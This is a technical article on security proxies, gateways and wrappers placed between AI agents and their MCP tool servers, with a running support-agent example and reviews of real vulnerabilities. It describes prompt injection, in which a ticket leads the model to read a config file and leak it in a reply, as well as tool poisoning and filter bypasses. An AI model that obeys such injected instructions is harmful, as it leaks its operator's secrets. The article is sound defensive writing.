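# Security proxies between AI agents and their tools

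## How agents reach tools, and who might attack the connection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a file reader or a database query. The model only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into a request, send it to the tool and bring back the answer. A security proxy sits on the path these requests take. It forwards, changes or refuses each message, and usually keeps a log.

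Many agents reach their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling tools that separate programs offer. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that developers could write to one standard instead of maintaining a connector for every data source. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it, and in December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, removed the opening handshake and the session that earlier versions relied on, so each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it. MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers aim to release the next revision on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release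 Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Host, client and server

MCP defines three roles. The host is the AI application, the client is the host's MCP component, and the server is the program that offers tools. The server can run on a remote machine or on the same computer as the host. One host can run several clients, and each client communicates with exactly one server.

The host is mostly responsible for security. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it controls which connections the clients may open, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

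Take a company that runs a customer-support agent on a virtual machine in the cloud. The agent has three tools, each behind its own server:

- a file tool, which runs on the same machine and reads files from its disk;
- a ticket tool, which a help-desk vendor runs elsewhere, and which reads customers' tickets and posts replies;
- a fetch tool, which another provider runs, and which retrieves a web address and returns the page.

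The host therefore runs three clients. An employee asks the agent to work through the open tickets, and ticket 8812 contains hostile text.

### One tool call from start to finish

Before the model can use the ticket tool, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry contains, among other things, a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host places these entries in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The model uses the description to determine what `read_ticket` is for and when to use it.

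A server may list fewer tools for a caller with narrower permissions. It may also change its tools later and notify any client that has subscribed to such changes.

The model now reads the employee's request alongside the tool descriptions and produces the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The client wraps that choice in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing requests and replies as structured text, and sends it to the server:

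```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "8812" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-agent",
        "version": "2.3"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
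  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of the message convention. The client chooses the `id`, and the server repeats it in the reply so that the client can match the reply to the request. `method` names the operation, here a tool call. Inside `params`, `name` identifies the tool and `arguments` holds its input values, which should fit the input schema. The `_meta` block holds the protocol revision, the client's name and version, and the optional features that the client supports. The client has to repeat these details in every request because no session stores them.

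Nothing in the message proves that the sender is `support-agent`, because the client fills in that field itself. The message also doesn't record why the model chose this call, so a program that sees only the message cannot tell whether the employee's request or a sentence in a document the model had just read prompted it.

The server looks up the ticket and returns a reply with the same `id`, a list of content items (here the ticket's text) and a flag that shows whether the tool failed. The host adds the text to the model's context, and the model reads it before choosing its next step. Error messages often enter the context the same way, so they are also outside text. For example, if the model supplies a date in the wrong format, the server can describe the problem in its result, and the client should pass that description to the model so that it can try again.

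Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that a human always be able to interrupt this loop by denying a tool call, and that clients show the user the arguments before sending them. When an agent works through tickets overnight, there may be nobody available to review its calls.

### The two transports

A transport is the channel that carries MCP messages between client and server, and the protocol has two standard ones. In stdio, defined in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server as a process on the same machine. The client writes each message as one line to the process's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output, the streams that any command-line program uses to take in and print text. The support agent's file tool works this way. The client does not have to log in to the server, which takes any credentials it needs from its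 environment, the settings that a process receives when it starts. Park (2026) explains in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* that MCP had little need for its own identity check because the trust boundary in a local setup is already whoever is using the host.

In Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, usually on another machine, and can handle many clients at once. The client sends each message as an HTTP POST request to a single web address. The server answers with one JSON object or with a stream of events that ends in the result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the revision of 26 March 2025 introduced this transport to replace an earlier HTTP design from November 2024. The ticket tool and the fetch tool both use it, so their messages cross networks that the company does not control.

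Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind `https` addresses, prevents machines between the client and the server from reading messages or altering them unnoticed. It also lets the client check a certificate that ties the server to its name, but this helps only if the client performs the check.

The client presents an OAuth access token to show that it has permission to read tickets, because TLS does not check permissions. The token is a string that an authorization server issues, typically after a user has consented. MCP makes authorization optional, but where a remote server supports it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires the client to send the token with every HTTP request.

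These tokens normally work for whoever holds them. The authorization server therefore ties each one to an audience, the particular server that should accept it, and MCP servers must reject tokens issued for other servers. Without this check, a malicious server that receives a token in normal use can present it to a different server that trusts the same issuer, as Dissanayaka (2026) describes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*. Dissanayaka also notes that OAuth records consent only once, when the user grants access, and that the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later. No token check removes this limit. Although a valid token is good evidence that someone granted access, it is weak evidence that they wanted a particular call.

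### Four attackers

An attacker's power over the support agent depends on which part of the arrangement they control. The least privileged of the four attackers only writes content that the agent reads. The customer who wrote ticket 8812 controls the ticket's text, but has no account on the cloud machine and has found no flaw in any software. However, the model receives the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the ticket as text in one context, and it cannot reliably tell instructions it should follow from material it should only work on. Prompt injection is text in such content that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. Corgea, a code-security company, argues that it is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can use its tools to carry out the injected instructions.

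In ticket 8812, a customer complains about an invoice, then tells the model to read a configuration file on the machine, fetch an address that the customer could not open from outside, and include what it finds in the reply. If the model complies, the client for each tool sends an ordinary call to read the file, fetch the address or post the reply. All three calls are well formed and go to servers that the company approved, and the two remote calls travel over TLS with valid tokens. The customer never interfered with the connection, so the mechanisms that protect it do not block the calls.

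An attacker who runs a tool server has more access, because they write the tool descriptions and results and see every argument the agent sends to the server. If the company installs the server locally, the attacker's code also runs on the company's machine. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts hostile instructions in a tool's description. This can work even if the model never calls the tool, because the host loads the description into the context as soon as the client has listed the tools.

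The essay *Why MCP security is different* describes a 2025 demonstration in which researchers offered a tool that supplied a random fact each day. Instructions in the tool's description led the model to leak the user's whole message history through a separate messaging tool, which the user had also approved. The model read the instructions from one server and applied them to the other. The researchers exploited no software bug, and the fact server never needed direct access to the messaging server, which the protocol's isolation is meant to prevent.

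The user's approval gave little protection in that case, because the researchers replaced the harmless description with a hostile one after the user had accepted it. A remote server can make this change at any time, while a local package changes only when someone installs an update. Most clients do not ask the user again when a description changes, according to Elastic Security Labs research cited in the essay. The fix is to keep a copy of the approved description and suspend the tool when the server returns a different one.

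*Why MCP security is different* treats a tool description as code that the model executes. That is a little too strong, since a model may ignore a planted instruction that a processor would run. It still seems right as a rule for defenders, because nobody can reliably predict which instructions a given model will ignore.

An attacker on the network path, such as someone who has broken into a router between the cloud machine and the help-desk vendor, controls neither the model nor the tools. If TLS is properly configured, they can only delay or block traffic and see that it exists. Without TLS, or if the client accepts a certificate it should have refused, they become a man-in-the-middle, someone who reads or alters messages without permission from either end. They can then change the arguments of a call, or insert their own text into a ticket on its way to the model, which gives them every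 ability the hostile customer had. They can also copy the access token. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token appear legitimate to the server that receives them. This attacker cannot reach the file tool's messages, because those never leave the machine.

The fourth attacker has taken over the proxy. Suppose the company places a proxy between the agent and its two remote servers. The proxy has to see calls unencrypted to inspect them, and depending on the design, it may also hold the tokens for those servers. An intruder who gets in through a flaw in the proxy's software, or with an administrator's password, can read and rewrite every call and result that passes through. They can also send their own calls with any tokens they find there, and delete the log entries that would expose the intrusion. TLS does not help against this attacker, because the client's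 encrypted connection ends at the proxy.

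## What it means to mediate a tool call

A proxy protects a tool only if every call to the tool must pass through the proxy. The conditions for such a check date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) considered the main threat to be a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs to defeat the operating system's controls.

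Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user may do. A working version must meet three conditions: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed because programs had to call its supervisor for input or output. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the supervisor mostly ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the check, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyze completely.

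Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* named the first condition "complete mediation", the term still used today. It means that the system checks authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a reliable way to identify who made each request. It also makes cached decisions suspect, because permissions may have changed since. An MCP tool list can become a cached decision. If a gateway removes forbidden tools from the list but does not check each call, an agent that loses permission to use a tool after receiving the list can still call it.

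Mediation applies to a particular resource. The company's proxy may check every access to the ticket system and none to the files on the cloud machine, so it makes little sense to call an agent "mediated" without naming the protected resource.

### Where a proxy can sit

A stdio wrapper is a local proxy that the client starts in place of a tool server. The wrapper then starts the real server and reads the messages in both directions. The company could put one in front of its file tool. A gateway is a proxy shared by many agents or users that stands in front of several tool servers, here the ticket and fetch tools. Some products do both jobs. The open-source agentgateway can start local servers over stdio and connect to remote ones, as the sample configurations in its *MCP authorization* show.

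An egress proxy controls which network destinations a process may reach, whatever protocol the agent uses. Most traffic is encrypted, so the proxy usually has to rely on connection details instead of content. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.6 can match rules against the destination's address, its port and the server name that a client sends when it opens a TLS connection. To read encrypted content, the proxy must terminate TLS, which means decrypting the connection and opening a separate encrypted one to the upstream, the server that receives the forwarded request.

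A router sits between the agent and the model provider. It carries prompts and model replies, so it can read a tool call the model proposes before the client sends anything to a server. A dishonest router could also change the call. A router that inspects only the requests going to the model reads a call's arguments one turn late, when they come back in the conversation history after the tool has already run.

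| Design | What it reads | What it can block | What never passes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| stdio wrapper | Messages to and from one local server | Calls, results and entries in the tool list | Messages to other servers; files and connections that the server opens itself |
| Gateway | Messages to and from the servers behind it, with the caller's token | Calls, results and entries in the tool list | Calls to servers that the client reaches directly; the servers' own onward connections |
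| Egress proxy | The destination of each connection; the content only without TLS or after TLS termination | Connections to unapproved destinations | stdio messages; local file access; connections that remote servers make |
| Router to the model provider | Prompts, tool descriptions, earlier tool results and the calls that the model proposes | Requests to the model and the model's replies | The calls themselves; everything that tool servers do |

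Ticket 8812 contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file, fetch an internal address and post what it found in a reply. A wrapper around the file tool can stop the read, and a gateway can stop the fetch and the reply. An egress proxy on the cloud machine allows both connections because they go to approved providers, and the fetch provider requests the internal address from its own network. Of the four, only the router carries a record of all three actions, but it cannot control a tool server that misbehaves or a host that calls a tool without consulting the model.

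### One call through a gateway

Suppose the company puts a gateway in front of its two remote servers, and the agent calls `read_ticket` for ticket 8812.

1. The gateway authenticates the caller. In the setup that Oh (2026), in *Securing and Scaling Goose-to-Java Agent Traffic With agentgateway*, builds, it verifies the token's signature, expiry date, issuer and audience.
2. The gateway filters the tool list. This happens before the call, when the client sends `tools/list`. The gateway removes the tools that this caller may not use, so their descriptions never enter the model's context.
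3. The gateway matches the call against its policy, usually by caller and tool name. It does this even for tools that it left off the list.
4. The gateway inspects the arguments. It might refuse a ticket number in the wrong format, or a reply that contains something shaped like a password.
5. The gateway attaches the upstream credential, a token that the help-desk vendor accepts and that the agent never holds.
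6. The gateway forwards the call to the vendor over its own TLS connection.
7. The gateway inspects the result. It can remove a secret from the ticket's text or withhold the text altogether. If the call had been `post_reply`, the customer would already have the message by this point.
8. The gateway logs the caller, the tool and the verdict, including for calls that it refused.

Filtering the list in step 2 cannot replace the check in step 3. *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* (Jausovec, 2026) treats only the check at call time as the security boundary, because a client can write a call to a hidden tool by hand. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) makes the same point about a gateway from the security company Tuskira, which refuses calls to a hidden tool even if someone has talked the agent into making them. Pogorelec also found a weakness in how the gateway handles step 1. If an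 administrator issues a key without binding it to a permission profile, anyone who has the key, including a thief, can pick any profile by naming it in a header.

Products differ in whether they check the name or inspect the arguments first. According to *About MCP guardrails*, agentgateway inspects the arguments first, so an external policy service may receive the arguments of calls that the gateway then refuses. This matters if the arguments are confidential.

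Agentgateway can also exclude a whole server for some callers before contacting it. If the client keeps a session, as older MCP revisions require, agentgateway checks the condition for exclusion only once, at the start of the session. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about remembering access decisions in this way, and a company that uses such conditions should back them with a rule that runs on every call.

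When a policy service rejects a call, agentgateway returns a tool result that is marked as an error and contains the rejection message. A model that reads the message may look for another way to do the task.

### A policy and three verdicts

Suppose the company decides that ticket work does not need the fetch tool. In agentgateway's rule language, its policy could read:

```yaml
mcpAuthorization:
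  rules:
    - require: 'jwt.sub == "support-agent"'
    - allow: |
        mcp.tool.target == "tickets" &&
        mcp.tool.name in ["read_ticket", "post_reply"]
```

`jwt.sub` is the caller's identity in the verified token, and `mcp.tool.target` is the server that offers the tool. Every `require` rule has to hold, and at least one `allow` rule has to match. The support agent now makes three calls:

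| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` for ticket 8812 | Allow | The caller, the server and the tool all match |
| `fetch_url` with an internal address | Refuse | No `allow` rule covers the fetch server |
| `post_reply` with the contents of a configuration file | Allow | The rule reads the tool's name and ignores the text of the reply |

The hostile customer wants the last verdict, and these rules cannot prevent it because agentgateway does not give them access to a call's arguments. Jausovec gives the example of a `deploy` tool, where a rule based on the tool's name cannot distinguish a deployment to a test system from one to the live system. Decisions that depend on the arguments need the separate inspection in step 4.

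This policy is an allow-list, which refuses whatever it does not mention. A deny-list would permit all of that, including tools the vendor adds later. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to base access on permission rather than exclusion because a mistake in an allow-list usually blocks something legitimate and draws a complaint, while a mistake in a deny-list usually lets something through unnoticed.

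An early agentgateway bug shows how much this default can matter. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, a policy that contained only a deny rule used to block every tool. Version 1.0.0 fixed the bug, and the same policy now blocks only the named tool. A company that had relied on the old behavior would have allowed every other tool by upgrading. With no policy, agentgateway allows every tool.

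Testing a policy with real calls is worthwhile because published explanations disagree about how agentgateway combines rules. Jausovec writes that it applies deny rules first, then requirements, then permissions, while Oh writes that it applies the first matching rule. A list with only allow rules gives the same results either way, but on Oh's account, a deny rule placed below a matching allow rule would have no effect.

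### Fixed rules and classifiers

The policy above is a fixed rule. It gives the same result whenever the same caller makes the same call, and an auditor can read it. A classifier instead judges content, for example by estimating whether a ticket contains instructions aimed at the model. It can catch wording that nobody listed in advance, but it also flags some harmless text and misses some attacks, and an attacker can keep rephrasing until a version passes.

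Fixed rules can also apply to content, though often clumsily. Oh's policy service refuses any call that contains strings such as `../`, `<script` or `constructor`. It would block a support reply that explains a constructor to a programmer but allow the plain English instructions in ticket 8812. The service also adds "guardrail-verified" to every tool description without examining any of them. The label proves only that the description passed through the service, but it could lead a model to trust a poisoned description.

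*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared logical rules, hand-written risk scores and a language model as judges of tool use. Each judge received the same structured facts about 20 scenarios and classified all 20 correctly. Performance dropped substantially without the rules about combinations of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside server, and about tools that behave differently from their descriptions. The scenarios were few and designed by the researchers themselves, but the result suggests that the choice of judge matters less than the facts and rules it has to work with. The company's gateway lacks one of the facts it needs, because the agent reads the configuration file over stdio and the gateway has no record of that read when the reply goes out.

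### When the check itself fails

If the policy service crashes, times out or loses its connection, a proxy that fails closed refuses the call, while one that fails open forwards it unchecked. Failing open suspends mediation for as long as the fault lasts, so an attacker who can overload the policy service can disable the check. Jausovec recommends failing closed unless keeping the server available matters more than enforcing the policy.

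A proxy that fails closed can cause outages that look like other faults. CNOE, an open-source community that builds cloud platforms, used a gateway that gave its authorization service 200 milliseconds to answer. When many requests for tool lists arrived while that service was cold, it missed the limit and the gateway refused the requests. The refusals appeared as "MCP server unavailable", according to CNOE's *Phase 1 Contracts* (2026), and the developers raised the limit to ten seconds. An operator who misreads such an outage may well turn off the authorization check to fix it.

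The settings that control what a gateway does when a check fails are easy to overlook. A sample configuration from IBM sets its ContextForge gateway to continue when a plugin fails, which would be a poor choice if that plugin were a company's only check on outgoing secrets. Until version 1.6, agentgateway let streamed model replies through when an external content guard failed partway through. It now rejects them by default.

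Sometimes a gateway has a working check but never runs it. In the LiteLLM gateway, an MCP call made within a larger request does not inherit the checks selected for that request, so LiteLLM advises administrators to turn such checks on by default.

### How current gateways compare

Agent Security Index's *The best open-source MCP gateways in 2026* (2026) covers eight products, including the four below. It compares their documented features but does not test them.

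| Gateway | Release | Main use | How it controls calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | 1.7.0, 27 October 2026 | Standalone or Kubernetes gateway for MCP and model traffic | Rules on caller, server and tool name; a policy service for arguments and results |
| ContextForge (IBM) | 1.1.0, 20 October 2026 | One registry and address for MCP servers and other interfaces | Plugins that run before and after each call |
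| Docker MCP Gateway | 0.44.3, 26 October 2026 | Tool servers in containers on developers' machines | A list of exposed tools; interceptors around each call; limits on the containers |
| Microsoft MCP Gateway | 1.0.0, 14 October 2026 | Tool servers on Kubernetes | Authorization, then routing of each request to an available copy of the server |

ContextForge leaves most decisions to its plugins. Each plugin receives the call as the previous one left it and can change it or, according to IBM's *Hook System*, stop it before the tool runs. Agent Security Index counts more than 40 plugins. They make the product adaptable, but anyone relying on it must trust every active plugin, and each one makes it harder to meet Anderson's demand for a check small enough to test completely.

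Docker's gateway starts each tool server in its own container, a restricted environment with a separate view of the machine. The gateway can therefore limit what a server does as well as what the agent asks of it. It logs calls by default, and Docker lists options to block certain network destinations, scan messages for secrets and cap each server's processor use. If the company ran its file tool this way, it could give the container only the folders needed for ticket work.

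The same gateway also shows how a check can fail Anderson's second condition. In versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1, a label in a container image could add arguments to the command that starts the container. Anyone who supplied a malicious image could run code on the host machine, outside the container and the gateway's control. Version 0.42.2 fixes the flaw (CVE-2026-55887).

Microsoft's gateway accepts only clients that use the MCP revision of 28 July 2026. Since that revision has no sessions, the gateway can send each request to any available copy of a server.

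### Scanners, hooks and shells

A scanner does not mediate tool calls, although Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* (2026) lists scanners alongside gateways. It examines a tool server before deployment and plays no part when the agent makes a call. It can find things that no proxy on the MCP connection could, such as code in the file tool that copies documents elsewhere without sending the client any message. Ravindran and Deochake tested this kind of vetting on 16 tools, half of them malicious versions with harmless descriptions. Their best configuration, which used descriptions, system-call traces and the effects of trial runs, classified 88% correctly. A scan's result can also become outdated, since a remote server can change its behavior the next day.

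A hook is code that the agent's own program runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. Nous Research's *Event Hooks* describes one for the company's Hermes Agent that can block a call or fail closed. A hook can cover both local and remote tools, and because it runs inside the agent, developers can give it context that never appears in an MCP message. It mediates tool calls if every call passes that point and the agent cannot alter the hook. But the hook and the agent usually run under the same user account. Hermes loads one class of hooks from a folder at start-up and treats a file's presence there as consent to run it. An agent whose file tool can write to such a folder can add code to its own program. Developers can address this by keeping hooks where the agent's account cannot write, or by running the same check in a separate process.

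The shell is the hardest case because it runs any command the agent types. The company might offer it as an MCP tool and send every `run_command` request through a proxy, but the proxy would mediate only the request, not what the command does once it runs. One short command can read the configuration file without the file tool, contact the help desk without the gateway, or edit the client's settings so that the wrapper no longer starts. Inspecting the command's text helps only a little, since a command can download a script and run it.

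Anderson found the same problem in database systems. A system that only answered queries could be reasonably secure on the machines of 1972, provided that it checked every reference to the data and its users could not write and run their own programs. A shell lets an agent do that, so the company has to place checks where the commands take effect. If only the gateway holds the help-desk credential, the vendor will reject requests that a command sends it directly. If the cloud machine's only route to the network runs through an egress proxy, and the agent's account cannot change that route, the proxy also covers connections that commands make. Neither measure protects the configuration file, which needs file permissions that the operating system enforces on every program the agent starts.

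## Local tool servers over stdio

The company's gateway never receives the file tool's messages, because the client starts that tool itself with a command from a configuration file. To put a proxy on that connection, someone has to change the command.

### Starting and stopping a server

When the host starts, its client might read this entry:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "file-server",
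      "args": ["/srv/tickets"]
    }
  }
}
```

`command` is the program to run, and `args` lists its arguments, in this case the folder the tool should serve. The client runs this command and exchanges messages with the new process, one per line, so a message can't contain line breaks. Model Context Protocol forbids the server from printing anything except these messages to standard output. The server can write logs to standard error, a separate stream that the client may save, forward or ignore.

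To cancel a call, the client sends a notification with the call's `id`. To stop the server, it closes the server's input, waits for the process to exit, and kills it if necessary. If the server crashes, the client should restart it. It can then retry the lost calls, since the current revision has no session that a crash could destroy.

### Inserting a wrapper

The company can insert a wrapper without modifying the client or the server:

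```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "mcp-wrapper",
      "args": ["--policy", "/etc/mcp/files.yaml",
               "--", "file-server", "/srv/tickets"]
    }
  }
}
```

The client now starts `mcp-wrapper`, a made-up name for any such product, and the wrapper starts the command after the double dash. It checks each line from the client and either passes it to `file-server` or returns an error itself. It also reads everything the server sends back. A result carries the `id` of its call but not the tool's name, so a wrapper with different rules for different tools has to store the tool name for each call's `id`.

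If the wrapper crashes, no calls get through unchecked, because the client has no other channel to that server process. The server's input then closes, and the server should exit.

The wrapper reads every MCP message on this connection. When the text in ticket 8812 leads the model to request the configuration file, the wrapper can refuse because the path lies outside `/srv/tickets`. But this works only if the server does what the messages describe and nothing else, because `file-server` calls the operating system directly to open files and network connections. A malicious version could answer a request for one ticket correctly while copying the machine's private keys to an outside address, and the wrapper's log would show one permitted call.

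The wrapper also cannot block code that runs at start-up. The server process is running before the client sends its first message, so hostile start-up code can finish before the wrapper has anything to check. Many configurations start the server through a launcher such as `npx`, which can download a package and run it. If the configuration entry does not specify an exact package version, the same command may run different code the next time the server starts.

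### What the protocol leaves undefended

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the official software kits do not protect the client and server from each other over the stdio transport. A malicious server can already run any code because someone started it, and a malicious client already controls the server process it started. The policy states that the transport "is not a sandbox" (a restricted environment that limits what a program can do). Anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce that limit themselves.

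The maintainers therefore do not treat it as a vulnerability if one side can only crash or stall the other over stdio. They do accept a report if an attacker can reach the same code over a remote transport or use it to escape a sandbox.

The client, the wrapper and the server normally run under the same user account, so a malicious server may be able to edit the wrapper's policy file or stop its process. Unless the company runs them under separate accounts, the wrapper fails Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the check.

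### The dispute over start commands

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that the way MCP starts local servers is itself a critical vulnerability. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes an "architectural design decision" in the official kits for every supported language. A kit passes a command and its arguments from the application to the operating system. The company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* adds that the command runs even if it does not start an MCP server. The application gets an error, but only after the command has run.

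This is harmless when the application's developer wrote the command. It is dangerous when a web application lets its users fill in the command, because they can then run programs on the application's machine. OX reported that it ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. Four of its cases show different ways for outside input to reach the start command:

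- Letta AI's interface offered only remote connections, but its server also accepted stdio entries from anyone who altered the request.
- LangFlow let visitors configure stdio servers without logging in. OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet.
- Flowise allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past the filter by giving an allowed launcher an argument that made it run something else.
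- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent write to the file that held the start commands. Prompt injection could add an entry, which then ran without any further action by the user.

OX's totals are weaker evidence than these cases. A system that uses the kit is exposed only if outside input can reach the start command, so the 150 million downloads do not measure how many systems are vulnerable. OX's figure of "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper limit.

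OX Security asked Anthropic to make developers define the permitted commands in advance, or at least to require a setting that marks arbitrary commands as dangerous. According to OX, Anthropic called the behavior "expected" and declined to change the protocol. It said the execution model was a secure default and developers were responsible for cleaning their input.

The maintainers take the same position on their own pages, without mentioning OX. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* states that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable". It requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the complete command, warn that it will execute code, and obtain the user's approval. In the revision of 28 July 2026, the client still launches the server.

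The maintainers have a point, since a function meant to start a program has to start one. But their statement about malicious clients and servers does not really address OX's web cases. The person who attacks LangFlow is a stranger, neither the client nor the server, whose input decides which program becomes the server.

Adding a list of permitted program names to the kits would not be enough to prevent these attacks, as Flowise's filter showed. A list of complete commands, including every argument, would protect a hosted platform whose developers know which servers they want to offer. It would not suit a desktop application designed partly to let users add their own servers, and it would have been hard to apply to Windsurf. The warning setting would block nothing by itself, but it would take little effort to add and could alert a developer who was about to pass a stranger's text to the operating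 system.

### When a web page can reach a process starter

When a local proxy starts servers on request, a web page flaw that would otherwise have exposed the page's contents lets an attacker run programs with the user's privileges. A web page cannot start programs on the user's machine, so a browser-based MCP client sends the start command to a local proxy, which runs it. According to Model Context Protocol, an attacker's script running inside that page can take the token that identifies the page to the proxy and use it to make the proxy run any command.

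MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing servers, has this design. Before version 0.14.1, its proxy did not require a token. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, attributes the vulnerability to missing authentication between the web interface and the proxy. A malicious website could exploit this if a developer visited it while Inspector was running, even if Inspector's own page had no flaw.

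Keeping the proxy off the network did not protect it, because the developer's browser runs on the same machine and can contact it. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, demonstrated the attack using an old browser weakness that lets public websites contact local services. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported the flaw in April 2025, three weeks after another researcher did. Version 0.14.1 of the Inspector added a session token and a check on which website a request comes from.

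### DNS rebinding

Lumelsky also reached Inspector through DNS rebinding, which can affect any local server that listens for HTTP requests. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's responses. But they identify sites by name, not numerical address, and a domain's owner chooses which address the name points to. An attacker can serve a page from their own domain and then point that domain at 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself. The browser still treats the local server as part of the attacker's site, so the page's script can call the server's tools and read the results.

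A server can block a rebinding attack by checking the `Origin` header, in which the browser names the site that a request comes from. Scripts cannot change this header, so it still contains the attacker's domain during the attack. Model Context Protocol requires every Streamable HTTP server to check the header and return a 403 error if the origin is invalid. Model Context Protocol's *server/middleware/originValidation* recommends also checking the `Host` header, which contains the host from the URL that the browser requested.

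Several official kits lacked these protections or left them off. The Go kit did not enable rebinding protection by default before version 1.4.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026). OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* reports that the Rust kit did not check the `Host` header before version 1.4.0. The Ruby kit checked neither header before version 0.23.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118*. Developers using these earlier versions could therefore have shipped servers that broke the official rules.

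The `Origin` check only protects against requests from browsers. Another program on the machine can omit the header or forge it, so a local HTTP server also needs a token or some other restriction on who can connect. A stdio server does not listen on any port, so a rebinding attack cannot reach it. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes a rebinding flaw in Docker's gateway that affected its two HTTP modes but not its default stdio mode.

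### Proxies that trusted outside data

Some local proxies start programs using data they receive from elsewhere. One is mcp-remote, which lets a client that supports only stdio use a remote server. The client starts mcp-remote as if it were a local tool server, and mcp-remote forwards messages over HTTP. If the remote server requires a login, it supplies the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser.

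Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote did not check the address properly. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that on Windows, mcp-remote opened the address through PowerShell, a command shell, which could treat part of a crafted address as a command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could run existing programs but had only limited control over their arguments.

Exploiting the flaw required the user to connect to a malicious or hijacked server, or to a legitimate one over unencrypted HTTP while an attacker on the local network answered in its place. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should now accept only web addresses for login pages and never open them through a shell.

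The Docker MCP Gateway flaw from the previous section (CVE-2026-55887) had a similar cause. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50746* (2026) shows that the image's label, which should only have described the tool server, could also set the container's user account and the host folders the container could open.

An attacker could exploit this if they controlled an image that the user referred to directly or that was in the user's catalog. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection* (2026) notes that the attacker's code then ran on the host as root, the account with full control of the machine. Docker's gateway stops programs inside a container from gaining extra privileges, but this container started with them. The patched gateway takes only descriptive fields from the label.

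### A local server that calls a remote service

Suppose the help-desk vendor replaces its remote ticket server with a package that the company runs locally. The client starts the package and communicates with it over stdio. The package reads an API key from its environment and contacts the vendor's service over HTTPS. Every useful call therefore sends data off the machine, although the company may think of the tool as local.

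A wrapper intercepts the agent's request for ticket 8812 and the text that comes back, but not the request that the package sends to the vendor. The package could use the same key to download every ticket, and the wrapper would still record one call for one ticket. The company's gateway would not detect this either, because the package connects to the vendor's ordinary service and not to an MCP server behind the gateway.

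An egress proxy could read that request only if it terminated TLS and the package accepted its certificate. Even then, someone would have to match the requests at the proxy with the calls at the wrapper to notice that one call produced a thousand downloads. Limiting the key is usually easier. If the vendor can issue a key that allows read-only access to open tickets and nothing else, the limit applies to any program that uses it. The company could also keep using the vendor's remote server, with the company's gateway checking each call and holding the credential.

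A wrapper placed in front of mcp-remote can read every MCP message, since mcp-remote passes them along, but it cannot see the login exchange, which mcp-remote handles directly with the remote server. The malicious address in CVE-2025-6514 arrived during that login, so a wrapper would have had no message to block.

### Controls outside the wrapper

A container that includes only `/srv/tickets` prevents `file-server` from accessing the configuration file, whether the request comes from the model or from hostile code in the server. This restriction also applies to start-up code, because the container exists before the server starts. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends leaving out the user's home directory, denying network access by default and passing in only the environment variables that the server needs. These protections depend on the options used to start the container,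 as Docker's flaw showed, so the company should set those options and never take them from the image.

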